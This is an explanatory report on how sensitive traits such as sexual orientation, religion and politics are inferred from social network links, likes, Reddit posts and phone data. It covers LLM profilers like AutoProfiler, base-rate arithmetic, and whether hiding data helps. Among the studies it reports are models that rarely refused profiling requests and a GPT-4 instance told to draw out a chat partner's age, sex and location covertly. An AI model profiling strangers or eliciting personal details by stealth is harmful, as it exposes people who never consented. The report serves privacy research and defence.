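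The predictions about outsiders were also modest in absolute terms. With 60% of users inside the network and 90% of those sharing their contacts, the forest correctly classified 52% of the outsiders who had at least one friend inside. If the outsiders resembled the sample as a whole, labeling all of them straight men would have been correct about 47% of the time.

The model classified outsiders more accurately when they had more friends inside the network, and when those friends had more friends themselves. For gay men, accuracy depended on the share of their friends who were gay. When the share was about a tenth, which was common, the model identified only 9% of these men. It identified clearly more when the share was between a fifth and a half.

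Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, returned to the Friendster data to study sexual orientation and relationship status. He found that the size of the network and the share of members who disclose their contacts multiply each other's effect. A simple example suggests why. If an outsider has 50 friends, 60% of them have joined, and 90% of those members have uploaded their contacts, the network can connect the outsider to 27 people. Halving both percentages would reduce that to about seven.

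### A mixed result from Twitter

Friendster had closed by the time of these studies, and nobody knew which members had shared their contacts. Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, therefore repeated the test on Twitter, a large network that was still active. They started with 1,017 randomly chosen users and found 68,447 people those users had mentioned at least four times. They counted anyone who had tweeted from Twitter's phone app as having shared their contacts, because the app collected them.

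For each of the original users, the researchers used only friends who had joined Twitter earlier and shared their contacts. They predicted that the user lived in the most common city among those friends. The median error was 68.7 kilometres, and 32% of the predictions were correct to the city. When the researchers used randomly chosen people instead of friends, the median error was 6,308.9 kilometres.

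That comparison makes friends look more informative than they are. The random group came from all over the world, so getting just the country right would have removed most of the error. Still, identifying the right city for a third of people who had not yet joined is a substantial result, especially for such a simple method.

In the second test, the researchers tried to predict what a person would later write in their Twitter biography by turning their friends' biographies into numbers and averaging them. Over all users, this worked no better than using random people, but it did work better for users with an above-average number of friends already on Twitter. Friends were therefore a much better guide to where a person lived than to how that person would describe themselves.

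Sexuality and religion could fall anywhere between these two. The Friendster studies provide direct evidence on sexuality, but Garcia and colleagues list religious belief among the traits still to be tested on non-users. Many people meet friends through a church or mosque, so religion may well be easier to infer than sexuality. But in a town where nearly everyone has the same religion, knowing a person's friends would add little to what an observer could already guess.

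Both datasets include only people who eventually opened an account, because researchers needed the real answers to check their predictions. People who never join may have different kinds of friends, and fewer of them online.

### Whose decision is it?

None of these studies shows that a platform builds shadow profiles of this kind, and the researchers said so. But a bug in 2013 revealed that Facebook had been collecting users' phone numbers and email addresses from other people's contact lists. Facebook officials said this was not a breach of privacy, because members had submitted the data voluntarily. The company has also denied keeping shadow profiles of people without accounts, according to Techlicious, a consumer technology site.

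When a Facebook member uploads an address book, the people in it have not agreed to anything, and many of them will never know. Facebook's argument about voluntary submission considers only the consent of the member who uploads it. Garcia and colleagues compare this to an externality, the economists' term for a harm that a deal does to people outside it. The terms of service are a contract between a user and the company, but the user's friends also lose some privacy.

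It would be unfair to ask an openly gay man to leave his "Interested in" field blank to protect his closeted friends. Those friends could cut their ties to him or hide their friend lists, but they would lose part of what they joined the network for. Hal Abelson, a computer scientist who co-taught the class that produced Gaydar, thought the project undermined privacy policies that aim to give people control over their information, "because you don't have control over your information."

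## What can language models read from ordinary posts?

Someone who hides their likes and friend list may still write a lot in public, and even a comment about a commute or a sick aunt is evidence about its author. Software can use that evidence in two ways. A trained classifier learns which word patterns go with a trait from the writing of people who have disclosed it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has already learned from a vast amount of general text, so an observer can give it a stranger's comments and ask for a guess.

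### Learning from labelled authors

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained and tested classifiers on comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type on the site. An embedding model turned each comment into a list of numbers, with similar lists for comments with similar meanings. They then trained logistic regression and decision trees on these lists, much as Kosinski and colleagues trained a regression on patterns of likes. The final run covered more than a million comments.

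Gender was the easiest trait to predict. The classifiers scored 0.254 higher in macro F1 than always giving the most common answer would. This measure combines precision and recall for each gender and averages the two results. If women wrote half the comments, always answering "man" would score 0.333 and the classifiers would score about 0.59. That corresponds to roughly 59% correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing. The gains for predicting whether someone was American and whether they were under 25 were almost as large, and those for four personality traits were between 0.20 and 0.23. Agarwalla and Sayer focused on combinations of forum and trait that had looked promising in smaller runs, so the average gain over all of Reddit would probably be lower.

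Those figures are for single comments, and most users write more than one. If a classifier were right about 59% of comments and the comments were independent, a majority vote over 25 of them would be right about 82% of the time. But one person's comments aren't independent. If a woman writes like most men in the sample, the classifier will get nearly all her comments wrong, and adding more of them won't help much.

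Forums about personal finance gave some of the best predictions overall. Agarwalla and Sayer suggest this is because people discussing money often describe their circumstances, for instance by mentioning that they are single men. Forums about feminism did not give especially good predictions of gender, despite their subject.

### Working from clues

A language model can infer a trait from a clue that appears in no labelled data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who complains about an intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. A classifier trained on labelled posts could make that connection only if its sample included enough people from Melbourne who wrote about hook turns. GPT-4 presumably learned it from unrelated text about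 traffic rules.

Posts can contain the same kind of clues about religion and sexuality. A man may mention that he is hungry because sunset is still an hour away, and a woman may complain about her wife's new boss. Neither is trying to disclose anything, and both might overlook the comment when removing revealing posts. In *Beyond PII*, a survey by Wang and Feamster (2026), 240 Americans did only a little better than chance at judging what a model could infer from short texts.

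An LLM profiler is a system that uses a language model to infer personal attributes from someone's writing or files. It needs no labelled sample to guess one man's sexuality, for example. This matters most for rare traits, because researchers struggle to find enough labelled examples of them.

Someone who asks a language model for a stranger's religion gets an answer, often with a plausible explanation. But without labeled data, they have no measured error rate for that question and don't know what base rate the answer reflects.

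### Eight traits from a few comments

Staab and colleagues ran the first comprehensive test of this method in 2023. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 randomly chosen Reddit users, about 11 per person, from forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. The researchers read the comments and labelled up to eight attributes for each user by hand: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine language models and compared the models' answers with their own labels.

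GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Of Meta's smaller Llama 2 models, a small version scored 51% and a large one 66%. On an older competition data set for predicting the gender of Twitter users, GPT-4 also beat all the earlier methods by a wide margin, although they were designed specifically for that task.

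The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles. They estimated that a model could do such work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times faster, which would cut the 112 hours to about half an hour.

The 85.5% covers only the labels of which the researchers were at least "quite certain". There were 1,066 of these out of a possible 4,160, or about two of the eight attributes per person. For the other three-quarters, human readers had either found no answer or did not trust the one they found, and the test did not measure how often GPT-4 would have been right.

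The labels also came from human readers who judged the text without asking the users. If a 40-year-old writes as though he were 25, the reader and the model will probably both estimate his age as 25, and the model's answer will be marked correct. A closeted man who invents a girlfriend could fool both too. A high score is still worrying, because it shows that the model reads about as well as a careful person does, but the score doesn't measure how well either would do on people who are hiding something.

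Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on posts from which a commercial tool had removed places, organisations, ages and similar details. The tool left in slang and mentions of local habits, and GPT-4 still got the writer's location right about 55% of the time, down from 86% with the original text.

A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out such clues. The researchers simulated this by telling one copy of GPT-4 to find out its partner's age, sex and place of residence while chatting pleasantly. The partner was another copy of GPT-4, playing a fictional person and told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, 59.2% of the first copy's guesses were right. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated ones.

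### Profilers that fetch the posts themselves

In the 2023 test, people still had to collect the comments and decide which attributes to look for. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated both steps with a system called AutoProfiler. It uses four agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. One plans the work, one collects posts, one extracts personal details from them, and one sorts out duplicates and contradictions.

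The researchers ran the method with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each in five months. It produced an average of 86 attributes per user, more than half of them sensitive, such as health conditions and relationships. In one illustration, a user choosing a car worries about fitting into a Mazda Miata, which hints at his height. Profiling a Twitter user took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, whereas a person would have needed an hour, or about $30 in wages.

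To test whether such profiles could identify anyone, Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn for the ten Reddit users who had revealed the most identifying details. They narrowed each user down to five candidates or fewer, and one user to a single candidate. They had no contact with the users, so they did not confirm the match. These ten were also the easiest cases. Users who wrote about sensitive matters generally revealed fewer identifying details, which suggests that many Reddit users already take some care not to reveal both.

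Du and colleagues could not check the 86 attributes against the truth, because the real users were anonymous. They therefore also used SynthPAI, a collection of comments that language models had written in the roles of 300 fictional people with known attributes. The table shows those results beside the 2023 results. The "single request" column uses the simpler method of Staab and colleagues, which gives the model all of a user's text at once.

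| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit users (Staab and colleagues) | GPT-5, fictional users, single request (Du and colleagues) | GPT-5, fictional users, AutoProfiler (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
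| Education | 67.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the others because the people, comments and labels were different. The last two columns are comparable, and they suggest that dividing the work among agents helps. But *GraphProfiler*, a later paper, reports that with GPT-4o, AutoProfiler did no better than a single request on the fictional users and failed to finish for 64 of 208 real Reddit users, mostly those with long histories. Either way, a single request already works well, so a profiler doesn't need an elaborate system.

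Some models can look up posts themselves. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the usernames of 1,384 people on X (formerly Twitter). These people had answered a survey in 2018, so the researchers knew their age, gender, social class and politics. The models searched the web for each account and chose an answer from a short list.

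Gender was the easiest trait to infer and politics the hardest. Every accuracy figure was above 50% except o3's for politics, and the researchers describe these results as substantially better than chance. But the categories were very broad. Everyone from 25 to 64 counted as an "adult", and the median age in the survey was 33, so a program that always answered "adult" would almost certainly have been right more than half the time. The researchers also merged three of the five social classes into "middle class" and three of the five political positions into "moderate". The test shows that the models could find and use people's profiles, but it is weaker evidence that they learned much from them.

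The models also assigned traits to accounts that showed almost no information. Alizadeh and colleagues had created 48 accounts for fictional people, but X suspended 21 of them, leaving only a name and a picture visible. The models were about as accurate on gender and politics for the suspended accounts as for the working ones. With so few accounts this could be a coincidence, but the models may have relied mainly on names and faces. Another model, Mistral, gave mostly wrong answers. When the researchers asked it to explain one, it replied that it could not open individual accounts.

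### What a phone adds

People don't expect anyone else to read their calendars and contact lists, so these can be far more candid than their posts. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See to find out what a language model could learn from such records. They paid 465 American adults $15 each to install it and share their contacts, calendar, current location and at least ten photos. Two of Meta's Llama models, running on university computers, then produced five inferences about each person, and participants rated how accurate theirs were.

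Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. They most often rated an inference accurate when the model's explanation cited telephone area codes (62.3%) or calendar entries (59.3%), followed by contacts (53.9%) and screenshots (52.9%).

This accuracy is of a different kind from the figures above, because Priva-See selected the five inferences that seemed most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, instead of answering a fixed list of questions. It could leave out everything else. Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that data brokers were right only 24.4% of the time, but the brokers had to get both a person's gender and age group right, so the comparison makes Priva-See look better than it should. However, participants judged statements about their own lives, which is better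 evidence than a stranger's reading of the same data. The researchers also had few photos and limited computing power, and a large company would have more of both.

Many of the errors were near misses. The model inferred that one participant had a personal connection to a horse, possibly as its owner or a frequent rider, but the person standing next to the horse in the photos was the participant's daughter. The largest share of the errors, a third, involved wrong assumptions about money, often because the model treated being in a rich neighbourhood as evidence of being rich. One participant explained that the moderately high income was her husband's.

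A phone also contains information about people who never installed the app. About 24% of the inferences were about "you or someone close to you", and nearly 10% were about a relative or a relationship. The model worked out from a calendar entry for an ultrasound appointment that a participant's sister-in-law, who unlike the participants had not agreed to take part, was pregnant. It inferred from a contact at a paediatric genetics clinic that the participant or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition.

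Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Many accurate inferences were about things they considered public, such as their line of work. When an accurate inference made someone uncomfortable, the reason in 65.3% of cases was that the subject was private. Some people objected to inaccurate inferences because of how others might use them. One participant, whose income the model had overestimated, worried about the tax authorities and burglars.

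Afterwards, 52% said they would change which permissions they gave to apps, and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they would now share more. Willingness to share photos fell the most. The researchers did not check what people did later, but used the results to propose changes to the permission prompts on phones.

### How much of this concerns religion or sexuality?

Most of these tests measured neither trait. The "REL" column in SynthPAI tables stands for relationship status, not religion.

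| Test | People or texts | Newest models used | Traits measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | 520 Reddit users | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 | The eight in the table above |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 1,384 X users | GPT-4o, o3 | Age, gender, social class, politics |
| Du and colleagues | Reddit and Twitter users, fictional users | GPT-5 | Open-ended for real users, the same eight for fictional ones |
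| Agarwalla and Sayer | More than a million Reddit comments | A small embedding model with trained classifiers | Gender, age, country, personality |
| Radway and colleagues | 465 phone owners | Llama 3.2 and 3.3 | Open-ended, including religion and sexual orientation |

Priva-See is the only one of the five with separate counts for religion and sexual orientation. Of its roughly 2,300 inferences, 104 were about religion and 32 about sexual orientation. Radway and colleagues report accuracy by source of data but not by trait, so we can't tell how many of these inferences were correct. The overall accuracy of 48.8% would be possible even if all 32 guesses about sexual orientation were right, or if all were wrong.

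Participants mostly rated the published examples accurate, but the evidence behind them was uneven. The model linked one participant to Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religious movement, because their calendar listed several of a local group's events, which is strong evidence. It labelled another a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many people in the area were. That participant agreed, but the same reasoning would have labelled every neighbour a member, whether or not they were.

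In the example for sexual orientation, a participant had the gay dating app Grindr among their contacts, and the model inferred that the participant "or someone close to them" was part of the LGBTQ+ community. That would also be true of many straight people with a gay friend or cousin, so even an inference rated accurate reveals little about the participant. In another case, the model treated a neighbourhood's reputation for diversity as evidence that someone was involved in the LGBTQ+ community.

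Language models may also start from the wrong base rates for these traits. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked four models to write profiles of people. All four made sexual minorities more common than they are in real statistics, and the religions they assigned followed stereotypes, probably ones tied to ethnicity. Inventing a profile is a different task from reading someone's posts, but if the same biases carry over, a model with little evidence would label too many straight people gay and would guess religion from a surname.

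Researchers have studied political opinion, another sensitive attribute, more directly. Besides the username study, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) examines it using online forum posts.

The five tests also used no models released in 2026. The newest was an August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the phone study, though published in 2026, used Llama models from 2024. A current model would probably do better on the ordinary attributes, since GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on all eight when both ran AutoProfiler. It's harder to say for religion and sexuality because there is no baseline figure for either.

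### Do the models refuse?

Companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, such as for help making a bomb, but the models have mostly complied with requests to profile someone. In the 2023 test, models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of these requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments about subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter meant for other content may have caused them.

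Du and colleagues found similar results with later models. Google's Gemini 1.5 flagged 8.4% of AutoProfiler's requests as unsafe and Anthropic's Claude 3 flagged 2.3%, while GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 flagged none. A model could still answer a request it had flagged. GPT-4o, o3 and a web-browsing version of Llama 3 never refused to profile an X account from its username. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) respond to this lack of refusals with a defence in which users alter their text before posting it.

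One difficulty for the companies is that a request to profile someone can look harmless. Working out that a letter's writer is elderly is part of understanding the letter, and a model that could not do this would be worse at ordinary tasks. The companies' rules are also unclear. Radway and colleagues found that Apple's conditions for using its on-device model did not explicitly forbid extracting private information about users, and they knew of no Google policy that specifically forbade using Gemini to infer it.

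These refusal rates may not apply when someone asks a model directly whether a named man is gay. Staab and colleagues asked about attributes such as age and income, and a model might treat sexuality differently. They also mostly used the commercial models through developer APIs, and the public chatbots may have extra safeguards. Models released in 2026 may be stricter or more lenient.

Stricter refusals by commercial models would stop only some profilers, because others can run a model on their own machines, where no company can refuse their requests. Llama 3, which Du and colleagues ran this way, was nearly as good as the commercial models at identifying celebrities from tweets with the names removed. Its accuracy was 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.

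## How often is the prediction right about one person?

Kosinski and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2013 study that their model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". The figure is an AUC, so each "case" is a pair of men, one gay and one straight, and the model picks out the gay man in 88% of pairs. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of men the model classifies correctly. Someone who looks up a stranger's likes has only one person to classify and no such pair to compare.

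The misreading persists in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026), which states that researchers correctly inferred people's political party from likes 85% of the time and their race 95% of the time. Both numbers are AUCs from the same study.

An AUC of 0.88 would not mean 88% accuracy even in a group that was half gay and half straight. Suppose that the scores of each half follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that both curves have the same spread. The AUC then depends only on d, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

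AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Suppose the two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.88 then means that the groups' average scores are about 1.66 standard deviations apart. The best dividing line is halfway between the averages, and it puts about 80% of people on the correct side.

### Ten thousand men

Gay men make up far less than half of any ordinary population. In a group of 10,000 men with the same share of gay men as the 2013 sample, 430 would be gay. Anyone using the model has to choose a threshold and flag the men who score above it.

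One possible threshold wrongly flags 10% of the straight men. It lies 1.28 standard deviations above their average and 0.38 below the gay men's average, so it correctly flags Φ(0.38), or about 65%, of the gay men. In total it flags 279 gay men and 957 straight men, so about 23% of the flagged men are gay.

A stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of the straight men produces a list of 109 gay men and 96 straight men. Precision rises to about 53%, but the list misses 321 of the 430 gay men.

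The table shows the same calculation for women and for religion, using the lower AUCs from the same study. The false-alarm rate is the share of people without the trait that the model flags as having it.

| Group sought | Share with the trait | Precision at a 10% false-alarm rate | Precision at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men, among gay and straight men | 4.3% | 23% | 53% |
| Lesbians, among lesbian and straight women | 2.4% | 8% | 17% |
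| Muslims, among Muslims and Christians | 10% | 36% | 63% |

The result for religion depends heavily on the share of people who are Muslim, here 10%. In a town where that share was only 1%, just 5% of the people the same model labelled Muslim would be Muslim at the looser threshold, and 13% at the stricter one.

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the general formula:

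precision = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

Here p is the base rate, and α and β are the shares of gay and straight people, respectively, that the model classifies correctly. If p is 4% and both α and β are 90%, precision is 27%. Even if the model identified every gay person, it would have to classify roughly 96% of straight people correctly before most of those it flagged were gay.

### Judging by stereotype

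Psychologists have had a similar argument about "gaydar", people's supposed ability to sense who is gay (the MIT project borrowed the name). In many experiments, volunteers judged photographs, voices or videos of strangers, half of them gay, and were right about 60% of the time. *Debunking the 'gaydar' myth* (Cox, Bischmann and colleagues, 2017) applies this accuracy to a population where 5% of people are gay. Among 100 people, the volunteers would correctly pick out three gay people and wrongly pick out 38 straight ones, so 93% of their "gay" judgements would be wrong.

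A strong cue has the same problem. *The science of stereotyping* (Lowe, 2015) quotes a hypothetical example from Cox in which every gay man wears a pink shirt and so do 10% of straight men. Someone who assumed that men in pink shirts were gay would be wrong two-thirds of the time.

In the paper *Inferences About Sexual Orientation* (2015), Cox and colleagues also tested how readily people use such cues. They showed participants information that supposedly came from men's social media profiles. Some of the men liked fashion, shopping or theatre, and others liked sports, hunting or cars. Compared with a control group, participants who had heard that gaydar was real judged the men by these stereotypes much more, and those who had heard that gaydar was just another word for stereotyping did so much less. Because the men were fictional, the experiment measured how much people stereotype but could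 not measure how often they are right.

Researchers disagree about whether faces reveal sexual orientation at all. Cox's team found that the gay people in earlier experiments had better-quality photographs, and that participants could no longer tell who was gay once the team controlled for photo quality. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences*, a reply by other researchers, cites dozens of studies since 1987 in which people did better than chance. The base-rate argument holds either way, because it accepts the 60% accuracy figure for the sake of argument.

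It applies less strongly to a statistical model, which can combine many cues, as with the five likes earlier. Such a model can be much more accurate than a person who notices only that a man likes shopping.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that three language models inferred users' demographic groups from stereotypical items, especially for gender and race. For some groups, the models continued to do this even after the user had explicitly said otherwise. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged authors' ages, and the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. That test used only three texts, chosen because their style did not fit the author's age, so it can't show how common such errors are.

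### What a ranked list is worth

In a later and more controversial project, Michal Kosinski, who led the 2013 study, and Yilun Wang trained a program to distinguish gay from straight people by their faces, with an AUC of 0.91 for men. Critics raised the base-rate objection that calling everyone straight would be more accurate. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang agree, but reply that this only shows that accuracy is a poor measure of a program's performance when a trait is rare.

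Their alternative is to look at the men with the highest scores. In their illustration, 70 of 1,000 men are gay. The 100 men with the highest scores include 47 who are gay, the top 30 include 23, and the top ten include nine. (Two bell curves with an AUC of 0.91 give nearly the same counts, which offers some reassurance about the calculation above.) Gelman and colleagues had written that the results did not suggest that more than half of the people such a program flagged in the general population would be gay. Whether that is fair depends on how many people the program flags.

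If the model based on likes were set to wrongly flag one straight man in a thousand, it would flag about 33 gay men and 10 straight men. But few of the 33 may be hiding that they are gay. Up to 5% of the gay men in the 2013 study had liked an explicitly gay page, which would be up to about 21 men in a group of 430. If the model ranks these men near the top, as seems likely, they could make up most of the 33.

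How much precision an observer needs depends on the purpose. An advertiser would be pleased with 23%, because an ad shown to that list reaches gay men five times as often as an ad shown at random. A high score doesn't establish that a particular man is gay, as the sceptics say, but a persecutor may not be looking for proof. A police force that already searches suspects' phones could use the same list to decide whose to search first. It would search 1,236 men instead of 10,000 and still find nearly two-thirds of the gay men, but 957 of the men it searched would be straight.

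### People who disclosed and people who did not

These calculations all assume that the AUC of 0.88 holds for men who never stated their orientation, which nobody has been able to check. The best available comparison comes from politics, because Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, sought out people who discussed politics without declaring a party.

The researchers started with 10,000 American users. For each of 1,500 of these, they paid five people to read up to ten political tweets and guess the user's party. They kept only the users on whom at least three readers agreed, about 3% of the original 10,000. Their classifier was right for 68% of this group. About 60% of the group were Democrats, so always answering "Democrat" would have done almost as well. The group also included only people whose politics a stranger could work out, and the classifier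 was not tested on the other 97%.

In the paper's table of results, a classifier trained on politicians was right for 66% of these users. The introduction gives the figure as only 11%, which Hinds and Joinson repeat. The table is more believable because, with only two parties to choose from, reversing an 11% classifier's answers would make it right 89% of the time. At 66%, training on politicians worked nearly as well as training on the quieter users themselves, so the main difficulty seems to be that quiet people provide a classifier with less information.

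If the AUC for men who left the field blank were 0.75 instead of 0.88, precision would fall from 23% to 14% at the looser threshold and from 53% to 28% at the stricter one. But gay men probably leave the field blank more often than straight men do, which would make the base rate among men who left it blank higher than 4.3%. If that rate were twice as high and the AUC were still 0.88, precision at the looser threshold would rise from 23% to about 38%.

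The samples are unrepresentative in other ways. The 2013 volunteers were mostly young people who had chosen to install a personality app, and the MIT project covered one university. Gelman and colleagues note that no representative sample of images of gay people exists, and surely none exists of their likes either. Kosinski and Wang tried to address this by testing their face program on Facebook photographs as well as dating profiles. But according to Gelman and colleagues, the gay men in that test had each liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay", which makes them unusually open even among openly gay men.

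Surveys can produce better labels, because people may tell a researcher what they would not put on a profile. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users whose survey answers covered nine characteristics, including how religious they were. The study was about which posts language models recommend. The same kind of data could also test attribute inference, though it would still miss people unwilling to disclose a trait in a survey.

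### Two boxes

The 2013 model was trained only on men labelled gay or straight. Men who listed both men and women as their interests were left out, but the model would still give a bisexual man a score. Kosinski and Wang also left bisexual people out of their study of faces. They say that some people labelled gay or straight may have been bisexual, and that correcting such errors would probably improve accuracy.

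Measuring how often the prediction is right assumes that each person has one correct label. Gelman and colleagues point out that same-sex identity, desire and behaviour are different things and often don't coincide. The "Interested in" field records only whom a man says he is interested in. If the model flagged a married man who sleeps with men but calls himself straight, that would count as an error, even though his behaviour is what puts him at risk in a country that criminalises same-sex acts. Gelman and colleagues recommend at least adding a third category for people about whom the classifier is unsure.

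Prediction looks much harder when the categories are finer. Earlier programs had succeeded only in telling publicly declared American liberals from conservatives. *Beyond Binary Labels*, by Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, instead asked people to place themselves on a seven-point political scale. Hinds and Joinson report that the resulting accuracies were between 22% and 27%, compared with 14% for picking one of the seven answers at random.

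### Other countries and later years

A model trained on Americans has no weights for pages that only Senegalese users like, and the pages it does have weights for may attract a different sort of person in Senegal. Its starting value would also reflect the American base rate, which would be wrong for Senegal. Kosinski and colleagues tested their model only on Americans, so their results don't show how badly it would do abroad.

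Someone could train a new model on local data, and the methods can work in other languages, though not equally well. Hinds and Joinson's review describes a study that predicted gender from tweets with 87% accuracy for Turkish, 83% for Indonesian, 76% for French and 63% for Japanese. Of the seven studies of sexual orientation in the review, one used Sina Weibo, a Chinese network. Local training data on sexual orientation would be hardest to collect in the countries where exposure is most dangerous, since few people there would state a same-sex interest on a profile.

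Models also become outdated. A like for *Desperate Housewives* is weak evidence about a man who was a small child when the series ended. Cohen and Ruths collected all their tweets within five days in May 2012, and list time and geography among the differences that future work should test.

### What 327 studies add up to

Solove supports his argument with an overview of 327 inference studies, apparently Hinds and Joinson's review, since the number and the list of traits match. Hinds and Joinson cover 14 traits and conclude that predictions are reasonably accurate overall. Accuracy often reaches 80% or more for gender and 70% or more for age.

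These accuracy figures depend on how precise a prediction the researchers wanted. In work on location, accuracy was 67% for a person's city, 81% for their state and 94% for their country. Most studies of age sorted people into bands, often with a single band for everyone over 35 or 40, and only 15 of the 157 predicted age as a number.

Reported accuracy also depends on how many guesses the model is allowed. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used a language model to infer personal details from 240 synthetic conversations. The model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. If a trait has only two possible values, a model allowed three guesses could get a perfect score by guessing both, without using the conversations at all.

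Hinds and Joinson criticize many papers for reporting simple accuracy but leaving out recall or a full table of errors. Without those, a reader can't work out what share of flagged people have the trait. The Friendster study did report them, and they show that its model missed nearly all lesbians.

### When the guess is wrong

Someone wrongly predicted to have a trait can suffer the same treatment as someone who has it. A man wrongly labeled gay may also find it hard to prove the prediction wrong, because no document shows that he is straight.

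Cox and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants treated a man worse when they guessed he was gay than when they knew it. Participants played a game that involved giving electric shocks to a man in another room. They knew one thing about him, either that he was gay or that he liked shopping. The researchers had used questionnaires to identify participants who were comfortable with their prejudice but wanted to hide it. These people tended not to shock the man they knew was gay, since anyone could have accused them of prejudice. They gave extremely high levels of shocks to the man who liked shopping, because they could say they hadn't thought he was gay.

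## Does hiding likes, links or profile fields stop the prediction?

Hiding a revealing item weakens a prediction, but often only a little, because other items carry much of the same evidence. In the earlier example, a man had five likes, each twice as common among gay men as among straight men, and the probability that he was gay came to 59%. If he hides two of the five, the odds become:

0.045 × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 0.36

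That is a probability of 0.36 / 1.36, or about 26%, which is still six times the base rate of 4.3%.

To get below 10%, he has to hide four of these likes and leave only one visible. A man with ten such likes has to hide nine. Hiding only two would lower the probability from 98% to 92%.

He could also accidentally raise his score by removing likes that suggest he is straight.

The effect of hiding a like also depends on whether other likes overlap with it. If a logistic regression has split the weight between *Wicked* and a second musical that nearly all the same people like, hiding *Wicked* removes about half of the evidence from the two likes. But if many users hide *Wicked* and the observer trains a new model, the second musical will get the full weight, and hiding *Wicked* will have almost no effect on the prediction.

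### Removing details and links from a whole network

The Texas study of political affiliation mentioned earlier, *Inferring Private Information Using Social Network Data* (Lindamood, Heatherly and colleagues, 2009), also tested the effect of removing the most revealing information from everyone's profile. The researchers collected almost 4.5 million details from users' Facebook profiles, and their friendship links. About 35,000 of the users called themselves conservative or liberal.

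The researchers removed from every profile the ten details that best revealed a user's politics, along with each user's ten most revealing links. They then trained their classifiers on half of the users and tested them on the other half. The table shows how often the predictions were right, averaged over five such runs.

| Information used by the classifier | Nothing removed | Ten links removed | Ten details removed | Both removed |
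|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile details | 79.4% | 79.4% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Friendship links | 71.6% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 60.7% |
| Details and links combined | 79.7% | 78.0% | 71.8% | 70.7% |

Removing links made the classifier that relied on links much less accurate, but it lowered the combined classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points, because that classifier could still use the profile details. Lindamood and colleagues concluded that removing only details or only links may not be enough. In their results, though, details seem to matter far more than links. Removing ten details lowered the combined classifier's accuracy by about eight points, and removing ten links as well lowered it by only one more.

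Even with both removed, the combined classifier was right about 71% of the time, though always guessing the more common answer would be right at least half the time.

Removing details can have unpredictable effects. When the researchers removed only the most revealing detail, accuracy dropped sharply, to about the level of always guessing the more common answer. Accuracy recovered when they also removed the second most revealing detail. The first detail was a sign of being liberal, and without it the classifier predicted "conservative" too often. The second was a sign of being conservative, so removing it corrected this imbalance. Each further removal reduced accuracy slightly.

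In a longer paper from the same group, *Preventing Private Information Inference Attacks on Social Networks*, Heatherly, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham (2013) added a third technique. They found that sanitising a data set weakened both local classifiers, which use a person's own details, and relational classifiers, which also use the person's connections. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) describes the three methods as removing details, adding or removing links, and replacing a detail with a vaguer one, such as changing "fan of the Boston Celtics" to "fan of basketball". On the group's Facebook data, removing details and links together reduced the classifiers' accuracy the most.

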